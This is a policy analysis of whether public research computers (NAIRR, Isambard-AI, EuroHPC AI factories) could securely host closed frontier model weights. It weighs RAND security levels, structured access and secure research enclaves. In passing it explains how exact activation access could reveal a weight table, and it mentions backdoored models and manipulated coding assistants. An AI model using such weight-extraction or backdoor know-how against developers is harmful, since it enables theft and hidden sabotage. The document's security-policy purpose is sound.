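# Whether NAIRR, Isambard-AI and the EuroHPC AI factories could securely host closed frontier model weights

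## What the three programmes are and what hosting closed weights involves

Three public programmes give researchers, students and smaller companies time on large computers: the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in the United Kingdom and the AI factories of the European Union. Governments set them up because few universities can afford the machines needed to train and study modern AI.

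Most of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, belong to private developers who keep the weights secret. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Outside researchers can usually do little more than send prompts to a closed model and read its answers. A public research computer that held a copy of the weights could let them do more, but the copy would have to be protected from theft.

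None of the three programmes appears to have publicly proposed hosting closed frontier model weights, so any judgement about whether they could do so securely is an inference from how they work. Their founders wanted to get many people onto the machines quickly.

### NAIRR

NAIRR began with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress asked for a task force to study whether a national AI research resource was feasible. The task force reported in 2023, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in 2024. Its stated purpose is to give researchers and educators computing, data, models and training that neither industry nor government would supply alone.

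NAIRR mainly brokers access to resources that other organisations own. Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits contribute to it. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, NVIDIA offered $30 million of support (most of it computing on the company's own cloud), and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. Developers of closed models have offered access to their models without moving the weights. Anthropic gave ten climate researchers access to its Claude model through an API, which lets a user's program send prompts to a model on someone else's servers. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for model access, for research on safety, evaluation and social effects.

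NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by its second anniversary, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NSF later reported over 800 projects when it announced a permanent operations centre. The centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner, will run the national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply machines, train users and take over the pilot functions that NSF thinks should last. At the end of 2026, NAIRR is partway from pilot to permanent institution, with central staff but hardware that still belongs to many owners. One strand, NAIRR Secure, deals with sensitive data.

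### AIRR

The British programme started with two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. A first stage worth £250 million paid for both, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Each university operates its own machine. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding body, provide the funding.

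Isambard-AI is by far the better documented of the two. Alam (2026), in *AIRRPORT*, a conference presentation on behalf of the Bristol centre that runs it, says it has about 5,500 NVIDIA Grace-Hopper chips in a prefabricated data centre. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, reports that it cost £225 million, ranks 15th in the world and sits in a room about half the size of a tennis court. It officially started in July 2025. Over roughly the next seven months, Alam counted about 900 projects and 2,000 users on the shared portal alone. The portal's designers aim to take a researcher from idea to access in days or weeks.

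Cambridge has added a machine called Zenith. *AMD, Dell та Кембридж запускають у Великій Британії інноваційну AI-лабораторію SAIL*, an article in the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, describes it as part of AIRR's expansion. Cambridge will also operate a sister machine, Sunrise, but ITPro's *The United Kingdom has the talent, research excellence and ambition* reports that the energy department funds it and the UK Atomic Energy Authority owns it. A British hosting site can evidently run separate machines for different funders and owners.

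The government has promised to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, from June 2026, sets aside £750 million for a national AI supercomputer that would start operating in 2030. Edinburgh's next national supercomputer is still in procurement, and EPCC (2026), the centre in charge of it, expects service to begin in the first quarter of 2028.

### EuroHPC

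The European programme has three layers that people often confuse. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that funds and coordinates supercomputers jointly with participating states. These supercomputers are the bottom layer and serve science in general.

An AI factory is an organisation built around one of these machines, or around a new machine suited to AI. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* describe it as an "ecosystem" that offers computing, support services and training in AI skills to European industry and scientists. Users pay nothing for access time under EuroHPC JU's calls. The EU has selected nineteen AI factories, but neither of the two Polish factories that the think tank Interface studied had opened when it published *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* in July 2026.

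AI gigafactories are still a plan. The EU intends them for the next generation of frontier models, whereas the AI factories are equipped for "mainly middle-range" models, according to official wording quoted by Interface. A January 2026 regulation defines a gigafactory as a site that can handle very large models from development to large-scale use. Reports of the programme's size range from two to seven sites. The larger version would include four sites with around 75,000 graphics processors each, nearly fourteen times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. In July 2026, Interface expected no selection before the last quarter of the year.

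Nobody can yet inspect a security design for the part of the European programme whose scale best suits a frontier model. The programme currently consists of national sites with a common funder.

### What weights are and why theft is permanent

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because a thief who takes them gets the result of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing. The thief then needs only enough chips to run the model, not the training data or the engineers.

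Physically, the weights are a set of files, and not an enormous one by the standards of a supercomputing centre. Take a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That makes one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy it is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

- at 10 gigabits per second, 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes;
- at 1 megabit per second, 8 million seconds, or about three months.

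Research centres have fast connections because their users move large datasets. Unless somebody throttles the line on purpose, thirteen minutes is nearer the mark.

A developer can't revoke stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies. The developer's account bans, filters on dangerous requests and usage logs run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. RAND concludes that a malicious actor who has the weights faces only a low barrier to using the model without restrictions. By 2024, Nevo and colleagues could point to at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

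Closed weights differ from the data research computers already hold more in who would try to steal them and how much they would spend than in the permanence of a leak. A leaked medical record can't be made private again either. RAND's scale is meant to measure these differences in attackers and their spending.

### Why researchers want white-box access

White-box access lets a researcher inspect or change a model's internal computations, as well as send prompts and read answers. The researcher might record the intermediate values the model produces as it reads a sentence, alter some of them to see how the answer changes, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to each weight. They might also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

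Safety researchers want to look inside models because answers can mislead. One NAIRR project, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. The team concluded that the risk was real. A reviewer who saw only the output of such a system could easily judge it safe. Access to the model's internals would give the reviewer another place to search, though they still might not find anything.

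Public programmes already support interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models. NSF lists progress in this field among NAIRR's goals. It also backs the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which will use a NAIRR-linked cluster in Illinois to let researchers explore the internal computations of large language models. NSF's account does not mention closed models, and much interpretability research needs only models whose weights anyone can download. The argument for hosting closed weights therefore also depends on the claims that some findings about open models won't carry over to frontier models, and that developers' staff should not be the only people able to check whether they do.

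### Storing weights, serving answers, running outside code

"Hosting" can mean three activities, and a machine that is fit for one of them may be quite unfit for another.

Storing the weights is the simplest form of hosting. The site keeps an encrypted copy, perhaps as a reserve or in preparation for later work. Nobody computes with it, so storage alone is of no use to researchers. The developer can keep the key. A thief can't use the encrypted file without the key, so protecting the weights means guarding the key and making sure that no unencrypted copy exists.

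Serving answers means that the site runs the model and outsiders send it prompts. Ordinary chips have to hold the weights in readable form while they compute, so protecting the weights depends partly on the site's administrators and software. Outsiders receive only text, but they might try to reconstruct the weights from the answers (extraction) or train an imitation on them (distillation). RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack would be against an average technology company with basic security, from 1 for low to 5 for high. They gave extraction and distillation no more than 3, even for the best-equipped states. They rated prompts that trick the surrounding software into running an attacker's code as more feasible, with a 2 for amateurs and a 4 for criminal groups and anyone stronger. The experts agreed that all such AI-specific scores were very uncertain.

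Full white-box research requires letting outsiders run code against the weights, which is the hardest kind of access to protect. The researcher's program runs on the same machine as the readable weights and can in principle copy whatever it can read. From its third security level upwards, RAND advises that people access weights only through a narrow interface, using as little code as possible and only code that is well established. A researcher's new experimental script meets neither condition. Nevo and colleagues also count access that an organisation has approved among their routes to theft.

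As a middle option between serving answers and running outside code, a site could offer a fixed set of internal measurements, run them with its own software and return small results. Researchers would have less freedom than if they ran their own code, but the weights would be a good deal safer. How much safer depends on which measurements the site allows and how large the results may be, since a long series of detailed measurements could reveal more than any single one.

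RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, a developer's internal use, a public API, and "on-premises" use, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. A public programme that hosted a developer's weights would fall under on-premises use, and also under research once visitors began to fine-tune the model. Both settings go beyond the API access that Anthropic and OpenAI offered to NAIRR.

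### RAND's five security levels

The common scale for model weight security runs from SL1 to SL5, and Nevo and colleagues published it in 2024. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop and includes the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attacker it addresses | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
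| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state support |
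| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, but the wording for SL5 is weaker: such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, so an SL4 attacker is a realistic threat.

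RAND drew up the scale from published guidance and interviews with 31 experts. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could manage each, and placed countermeasures at the lowest level where the attack became feasible. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and leaves open which models need which level. A claim that a machine "is SL3" is therefore a judgement rather than a certification.

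For public programmes, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most because SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND's typical insider is an employee, such as a senior researcher, rather than a visiting academic. But a visitor with white-box access also has legitimate access to the weights, which is what makes an insider dangerous. A programme that lets hundreds of visitors run code on a frontier model should therefore plan for insiders as well as outside attackers. SL3 looks like the minimum for white-box hosting, and a developer worried about foreign governments would ask for a higher level.

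The scale is now more than two years old, and RAND does not seem to have replaced it. Two later documents build on it. One of them, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), turns the top level into draft requirements. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. That goal is an advance on 2024, when RAND said SL5 was not yet possible. Version 0.1, of March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, because nobody can add them at short notice. That favours machines still being planned, like the British one for 2030, over those already running. The draft also puts interpretability work in the same innermost zone as training, so it evidently does not treat looking inside a model as a light form of access.

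The other document, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), supplies a parallel five-level scale for the know-how behind AI systems and does not change the scale for weights. This know-how matters for hosting because a site that runs a closed model also needs software that reflects how the developer built the model. The document warns that some secrets fit into a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen. A developer might therefore trust a site with encrypted files but still hesitate to show its staff how the model works.

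### Three possible answers

One answer is for developers or specialised secure facilities to hold the weights instead and give outside researchers access through controlled channels. NAIRR, AIRR and EuroHPC would continue their work with open models, which they do well.

Another approach is to extend the secure zones that research computing centres already run for sensitive data such as health records. On this view, the centres have long experience vetting projects, restricting users and checking what leaves the zones, and closed weights are one more sensitive asset that needs stricter settings.

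The remaining option is to build a separate tier inside the public programmes, with its own machines or partition, users, staff rules and contracts. Independent researchers would still have a public facility where they could study the internals of frontier models, but it would work very differently from the rest of the programme.

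## The case for keeping closed weights off public research machines

Keeping a frontier model off a public research computer is the surest way to prevent a leak from that computer. The case for leaving the model with its developer, or at a secure government site, rests on three claims: that every extra copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft, that tighter security would slow down thousands of users who have no interest in closed models, and that much of the research doesn't need the weights on site. No single source seems to make all three claims about these programmes, so the case has to draw on several.

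### Every copy is another target

Storing weights at a second site raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that a public site with weaker security has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or about 12%. Even if the developer eliminated its own risk, the total would fall only to 10%.

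Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, come closest to this view. They think leaks by outside evaluators are unlikely, but they rank white-box access as the riskiest kind. They advise reducing the risk by using interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers or by bringing the evaluators to the developer. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also worries about theft and tampering, and its *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends time limits on access.

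Nobody has good figures for how large the risk is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unanswered research question how different kinds of access affect model theft. Still, putting a copy on a public machine seems likely to raise the risk, unless the machine is so well defended that the copy adds almost nothing.

### What ordinary users would lose

The claim that hosting closed weights would slow ordinary researchers down is an inference from the programmes' size and purpose. None of the three seems to have argued this in public, perhaps because none has proposed hosting such weights. NAIRR has supported thousands of students, and AIRR's portal aims to get a researcher onto a machine within days or weeks. A biologist who wants to run an open model gains nothing from background checks, a restricted network or a ban on unfamiliar software.

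Hosting closed weights would also put pressure on staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards for outside access require time and experience, and that even frontier companies may lack people with both. University computing centres are unlikely to have more such people.

However, this objection applies only if a programme puts closed weights and ordinary projects under the same rules. Giving the weights their own machine could spare most users the delay, although the programme would still have to find the money and staff.

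### Prompting through an interface

The case depends mainly on the claim about remote access, because if that claim is wrong, keeping the weights off public machines means giving up the research. Remote access is a form of structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled channel and never receive a copy. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presented structured access as a way to get some of the benefits of publishing a model without all the risks. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests giving researchers "minimal sufficient access", meaning no more than their work requires.

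Prompting through an API is the most basic channel. A researcher can send thousands of prompts and count the results, which is enough for a lot of work on model behavior, including accuracy, bias, persuasion, refusals and social effects.

A developer can give researchers much more access without revealing the model's internals. It can switch off the filters around the model, show the model's written reasoning, or offer a version without safety training. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that researchers can study the "base model", an earlier form of the model, through an interface without having the weights.

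Prompting is much less effective at finding rare or hidden behavior. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, a researcher needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, which is feasible. But if the model misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase, known as a backdoor, no number of prompts without that phrase will reveal it. Charnock and colleagues therefore describe prompting as unreliable for detecting backdoors.

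Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each piece of text. Researchers can use these to calculate the chance of a particular answer directly, instead of sampling repeatedly until it appears. But outsiders can also use them to work out parts of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers.

### Fine-tuning through an interface

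For remote fine-tuning, the researcher uploads example prompts and desired answers. The developer's server trains a copy of the model on them and keeps the altered copy. The researcher then sends prompts to that copy.

This lets researchers run experiments that they can't run by prompting, such as testing whether a model that refuses a dangerous task could do it. Charnock and colleagues say such tests give a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

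The researcher still can't see what changed inside the model. They also depend on the developer to accept their examples, because a filter that blocks dangerous training data would block this experiment. And an ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't let users change the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong each answer is during training. Charnock and colleagues count being able to write a new one as white-box access.

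### Remote requests for activations

Researchers can also study a model's intermediate values, known as activations, from a distance, and a publicly funded system already lets them do it with open models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the software behind the National Deep Inference Fabric, the NSF-backed service at Northeastern University. An experiment goes through these steps:

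1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model, which gives the layout of its parts but contains no weights.
2. They write the experiment in Python on their own computer. In one example, the code forces three neurons in a small Llama model to a high value while the model reads "The truth is the".
3. The software does not run this code straight away. It records the operations as a graph and sends the graph to the server.
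4. The server, which already has the model in memory, carries out the researcher's operations in between the model's own.
5. The server sends back the values that the researcher asked to save. In the example, the model's next word turns from "truth" into "lie".

Researchers can read and change activations this way, calculate gradients (how sensitive the output is to each internal number) and train small additions to the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say their system can express any experiment researchers could write with the usual tools on their own machines. That covers most of what people mean by white-box research.

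They admit that the service offers no closed models, but think companies could adopt its design and still keep their weights secret. This is plausible, though a closed version would need more protection than the open one has. Many parts of a model multiply a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W to give an output y = Wx. If a researcher can choose x and read y exactly, setting the first input to 1 and the others to 0 reveals the first column of W. Doing the same for each input in turn reveals the whole table. A layer with 10,000 inputs would take 10,000 measurements, which a computer could make quickly.

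The existing service lets users work on a copy of the weights so that no experiment damages the shared model. This doesn't keep the weights secret, and it doesn't need to, because anyone can already download these models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the service's speed rather than its resistance to theft. A developer of a closed model would have to limit which values users could set, how precisely they could read the results and how much data they could take away. Such limits would rule out some research, including any direct study of the weights.

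Developers know how to build tools for inspecting large models on a remote cluster, and Anthropic has an internal one called Garçon. Garçon lets researchers run any code they like, so different users can't safely share one running model, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. A developer can tolerate that risk among its own employees, but much less so among outside users.

### How much research this covers

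Audit researchers disagree about how much access is enough, but mostly about the depth of access rather than where the weights are stored. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least to be able to prompt an AI system repeatedly, because its answers show how it would behave in practice. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that prompting alone is too little for a rigorous audit, because auditors with white-box access can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. But Charnock and colleagues cite Casper's paper for the idea that an interface can provide some of these tools while the weights stay where they are.

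Charnock and colleagues would vary the depth of access with the circumstances. Prompting might be appropriate for a minor update to an existing model, limited access to internals for a release with much greater abilities, and full white-box access when a decision to deploy depends on the result.

Interpretability is the hardest case. *Beyond Release* (2025) says that it often requires model weights, but the Northeastern service shows that the weights needn't run on the researcher's computer. The exceptions are studies of the weights themselves and experiments that return more data than a cautious developer would allow.

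Researchers also have plenty left to do with open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, even though far better open models were available. Part of the problem was engineering, since a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory to run. The survey is two years old, and the gap between the models studied and the best open ones may have narrowed, but public computers can close this kind of gap without hosting closed weights.

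The interfaces developers offer today do much less than they could. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found in 2024 that existing interfaces lacked the depth and flexibility that much outside research needs. In 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described access to model internals as "highly limited".

### What the programmes already offer

NAIRR already gives some researchers access to closed models without holding the weights. Besides the credits for safety research, OpenAI pledged up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Microsoft's cloud credits also cover OpenAI models on Azure. NSF lists these as commitments from the pilot phase, so some may have lapsed. The access is also fairly shallow, since NSF describes credits, accounts and API access but doesn't mention activations or gradients for any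 closed model.

*DOE is Enabling Artificial Intelligence Research Infrastructure, Development, and Use* lists computers, datasets and training as the Department of Energy's contributions to NAIRR. The computers include experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory, but the list includes no closed models.

In May 2026 Argonne also launched a separate "inference service", which runs models on the laboratory's machines and answers researchers' requests over the network. Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* reported that the models included "commercial and in-house options". A reader could easily take this to mean that a government laboratory was serving closed commercial models to scientists, which would make the service a counterexample.

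The service, run by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), apparently hosts no closed frontier models. The models from companies on ALCF's published list are Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Mistral's models, NVIDIA's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss, all of which anyone can download. The rest are mostly academic or scientific models, including Argonne's own AuroraGPT. A newer catalogue, in training slides from ALCF (2026), adds larger models from Mistral and NVIDIA but no closed frontier model. ALCF also invites users to ask about private deployments, but doesn't publish what those contain.

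People with Argonne or ALCF accounts can log in to the service through a web page, and ALCF's *AI Inference* says that staff of other Department of Energy laboratories can request access. Users can submit up to 150,000 requests in one file if the file is in a shared project area or a folder that everyone on the system can read. This arrangement works well for open science, but it suggests that much would have to change before anyone stored closed weights there.

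### The Los Alamos precedent

OpenAI has let the weights of a closed model run on a government supercomputer. In January 2025 it announced an agreement to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico (OpenAI, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado was running o3 on a classified network by August. Its users come from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories.

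So developers don't object on principle to weights leaving their own servers. But apart from the hardware, the arrangement has little in common with a public research programme. Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, the same type that Isambard-AI uses, though Venado is the smaller machine. The important differences are in the network, the users and the purpose. Venado's work includes studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI said that it would review the uses carefully and that its own researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. A university machine that admits new projects every week has no such review or security-cleared advisers.

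The laboratory's scientists also use o3 as a tool. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos mentions anyone inspecting the model's internals, or visiting academics running their own code against the weights. The Los Alamos deployment therefore shows that a secure government site can serve answers from a closed model, but it is poor evidence about white-box research, especially on an open machine.

It is disputed whether the weights were always on the classified network. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) dates Venado's move to that network to August 2025. According to a passage of Vox's reporting that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative with armed guards brought the weights in locked briefcases in May, and Venado did general scientific work until August. Los Alamos says only that the machine moved "earlier this year",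 and neither it nor OpenAI explains how the weights arrived. If Vox is right, the weights spent some months outside the classified network, though still inside a weapons laboratory.

### Who controls the access

A developer that runs the interface decides who gets access, what they may measure and when they have to stop. This is awkward when the research is meant to check the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that outside access still depends on developers' discretion. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

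Unless a law required developers to hand over their weights, hosting them on public machines would still depend on the developers' consent, as access through an interface does. A developer could refuse, attach conditions or withhold its newest model. Developers will probably agree more readily to provide an interface, because they can switch it off.

A better remedy is to leave the weights where they are but have someone other than the developer choose the researchers. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme. NAIRR already has a portal and a process for allocating resources, so it could plausibly choose the projects, while developers would provide an agreed depth of access for an agreed time. Mozilla also wants developers to keep model versions clear and stable, and to promise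 not to punish researchers who act in good faith. Choosing the researchers would still be difficult. *Beyond Release* warns that a programme that admits people by priority field may miss unforeseen contributions.

Even with an independent gatekeeper, a remote researcher has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the public uses, and that the activations it returns are real. Zero-knowledge proofs are a possible solution. They let someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. But Charnock and colleagues think tools of this kind probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Until then, a researcher who suspects the developer of cheating has good reason to want someone else to hold a copy of the weights.

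## The case for extending the secure zones built for sensitive data

Research computing centres already protect other people's confidential data. When a hospital or a government department lets outsiders study its records on a supercomputer, the centre closes off part of an existing machine and applies stricter rules there, so nobody has to build a new one. If this is secure enough for the health data of half a million people, it may also be secure enough for a model's weights, perhaps with tighter settings.

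This approach also answers two of the objections to hosting. The strict rules apply only inside the secure zone, so ordinary users avoid the extra checks. The developer also would not have to be the only one holding the model that researchers want to check. But the zones' designers meant them to protect patients and government records, so applying their work to model weights is an inference.

### The Five Safes

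Many secure zones for research take the form of a trusted research environment (TRE), a controlled system in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data and staff check the results before they leave. A common way to organise the rules is a framework called the Five Safes. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) recommends it for NAIRR and explains the five parts roughly as follows:

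- **Safe projects:** someone reviews and approves the research before it starts.
- **Safe people:** researchers sign security agreements, complete training and accept monitoring.
- **Safe settings:** the work takes place on a centrally managed platform with suitable security.
- **Safe data:** staff protect the data against theft and against re-identification, which means working out whose record an anonymous one is.
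- **Safe outputs:** contracts and technical controls limit what researchers can export, and staff monitor it.

No single safeguard has to be perfect, because a dishonest researcher who gets through the project review still has to get the data out of a closed system and past whoever checks the results.

### The plan for NAIRR-Open and NAIRR-Secure

The Task Force wanted NAIRR to start with at least two zones. NAIRR-Open would prioritize ease of use, with a single login and practices borrowed from two decades of open science computing, and would be suitable for classroom use. NAIRR-Secure, which would prioritize data security, would consist of one or more secure enclaves (parts of a computing system closed off from the rest) that all follow the same security controls.

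A specialised provider would run the secure zone. Besides the normal duties of a NAIRR provider, it would monitor security and make sure its projects complied with the controls. Some data owners, such as federal agencies, would also require the provider to obtain an Authorization to Operate, in which a responsible official formally accepts the risk of running a system.

NAIRR's original design includes much of the separation that closed weights would need. It calls for "at least two" zones, which leaves room for a third. The Task Force also acknowledged some conflict between an open research environment and protecting intellectual property. It wanted NAIRR to have at least one machine capable of training a model with a trillion weights, so it expected hardware on the right scale.

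The secure zone would have to be able to meet the rules for health records under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), government information that is sensitive but not classified. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out how an organisation outside the federal government should keep CUI confidential. The document, usually called NIST SP 800-171 after the US standards agency that publishes it, groups its requirements into 17 families, including access control, staff security, physical protection and incident response. Federal agencies make the requirements binding by writing them into contracts.

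SP 800-171 suits a secure zone inside a larger machine. An organisation can isolate the components that handle CUI, physically or through software and network design, and apply the requirements only to those components and the ones that protect them. Some requirements leave values for the agency to set, such as how long an unused account may stay open or which kinds of encryption to use. A developer could presumably adopt the standard and set stricter values.

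Computing centres can build secure zones on shared machines. Bruch (2026), in *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center added an SP 800-171 environment to its campus cluster in June 2026. Researchers can use it for genetic and other restricted data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whether they rent time on the cluster or buy their own part of it. The same centre leads NAIRR's new operations centre, so NAIRR's coordinators will have colleagues who know how to build such an environment. However, to get the data, researchers need their own institution to attest that the system complies, and a model developer might want an outside inspection instead.

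### What NAIRR Secure has delivered

The NAIRR pilot kept the name NAIRR Secure for a strand of work led by the Department of Energy (DOE) and NIH. At the launch, DOE (2024) promised to assemble exemplars of privacy-preserving resources. It also kept its Summit supercomputer running until October 2024 to support this work, and offered Summit's users access to CITADEL, a security framework at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

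CITADEL is probably the best American evidence for extending a secure zone. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *NCCS introduces CITADEL security framework* (2021) explains that CITADEL lets researchers use health records and personal information on the facility's supercomputers. They can also use data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for military technology. In one project it describes, researchers opened a secure tunnel from a separate data system to the Summit supercomputer to study correlations among millions of parameters from veterans' health records.

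Oak Ridge has since dismantled Summit, but it is still investing in CITADEL. According to OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025), engineers installed 18 petabytes of storage for the secure enclave in December 2024 and added a cabinet from Summit's old storage system in August 2025. The first 18 petabytes alone could hold 18,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, so storage capacity wouldn't prevent the enclave from hosting model weights.

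NAIRR Secure itself has produced less. One Oak Ridge team used its resources to develop models that automate cancer reports, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. Companies pledged support, including $2.6 million from Datavant, partly in tools for linking records without exposing people's identities. But in mid-2026 NSF still described NAIRR Secure as "exploring" secure infrastructure. DOE's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)*, an undated web page, still lists Summit among the department's contributions and names no dedicated secure machine.

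By January 2026, researchers could apply through NAIRR for one specialised secure environment, which came from another federal project. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists it as an enclave for statistical analysis of federal data, run for the National Secure Data Service. The contractor, NORC at the University of Chicago, received about $9.0 million in 2024 to build a testbed (America's DataHub, *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service*).

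NORC's experience suggests that getting a secure system approved can be as hard as building it. In its list of lessons learned, which America's DataHub also published, NORC reported that the tight timetable for the Authorization to Operate left less time for other tasks, and that any delay put the project at risk. Federal officials understand statistical systems like NORC's well, but they have much less experience judging systems that hold frontier models.

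The new operations centre may not fill the gap. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) asks the centre to set security requirements for users, partners and resources. But NSF won't pay it to buy or run research hardware, and the milestones for its first two years don't mention a secure zone.

Congress has also ordered a separate pilot of secure computing enclaves at universities. The statute, published on GovInfo, calls for templates for policies and security plans, and for a confidential list of every compiled component of the software, firmware or other products that a university would need to deploy another enclave. The pilot would run for at least three years if Congress funds it. The templates could make a secure zone for model weights cheaper to set up, although lawmakers were not writing about weights.

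The United States therefore has working secure zones around NAIRR, some run by organisations that belong to it. In 2023 the Task Force proposed a common zone with uniform controls and its own provider, but this doesn't seem to exist yet.

### FRIDGE on Dawn and Isambard-AI

Britain has a more specific design for its AI supercomputers, called FRIDGE (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension). Few TREs have enough computing power, and most supercomputers lack the rules for handling sensitive data, so FRIDGE lets an existing TRE borrow part of a supercomputer and run it under the TRE's own rules. The Alan Turing Institute leads the project with University College London, Cambridge and Bristol.

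O’Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, a presentation by the institute's director of research engineering, explains how to set up the borrowed part, known as a satellite TRE. Together with the project's other documents, it gives this sequence:

1. The hosting site, Cambridge or Bristol, isolates a group of computers within the supercomputer. They can no longer reach the internet or the rest of the machine.
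2. The site hands control to the organisation that runs the TRE, such as the Turing Institute or King's College London. This TRE operator installs its own environment.
3. The operator opens a secure tunnel between the satellite and its home TRE. The two can communicate with each other and with nothing else.
4. Researchers' jobs run on the supercomputer, and the results return through the tunnel to the home TRE. The operator is responsible for checking outputs there.
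5. When the work ends, the operator removes the satellite, which was temporary from the start, and the site can use the computers for something else.

Removing weights would need particular care. The operator encrypts data before handing it over, so destroying the key would make any leftover encrypted files useless, but it wouldn't erase readable fragments in a computer's memory or temporary files. The site and the operator would have to agree on how to wipe those and how to prove they had done it.

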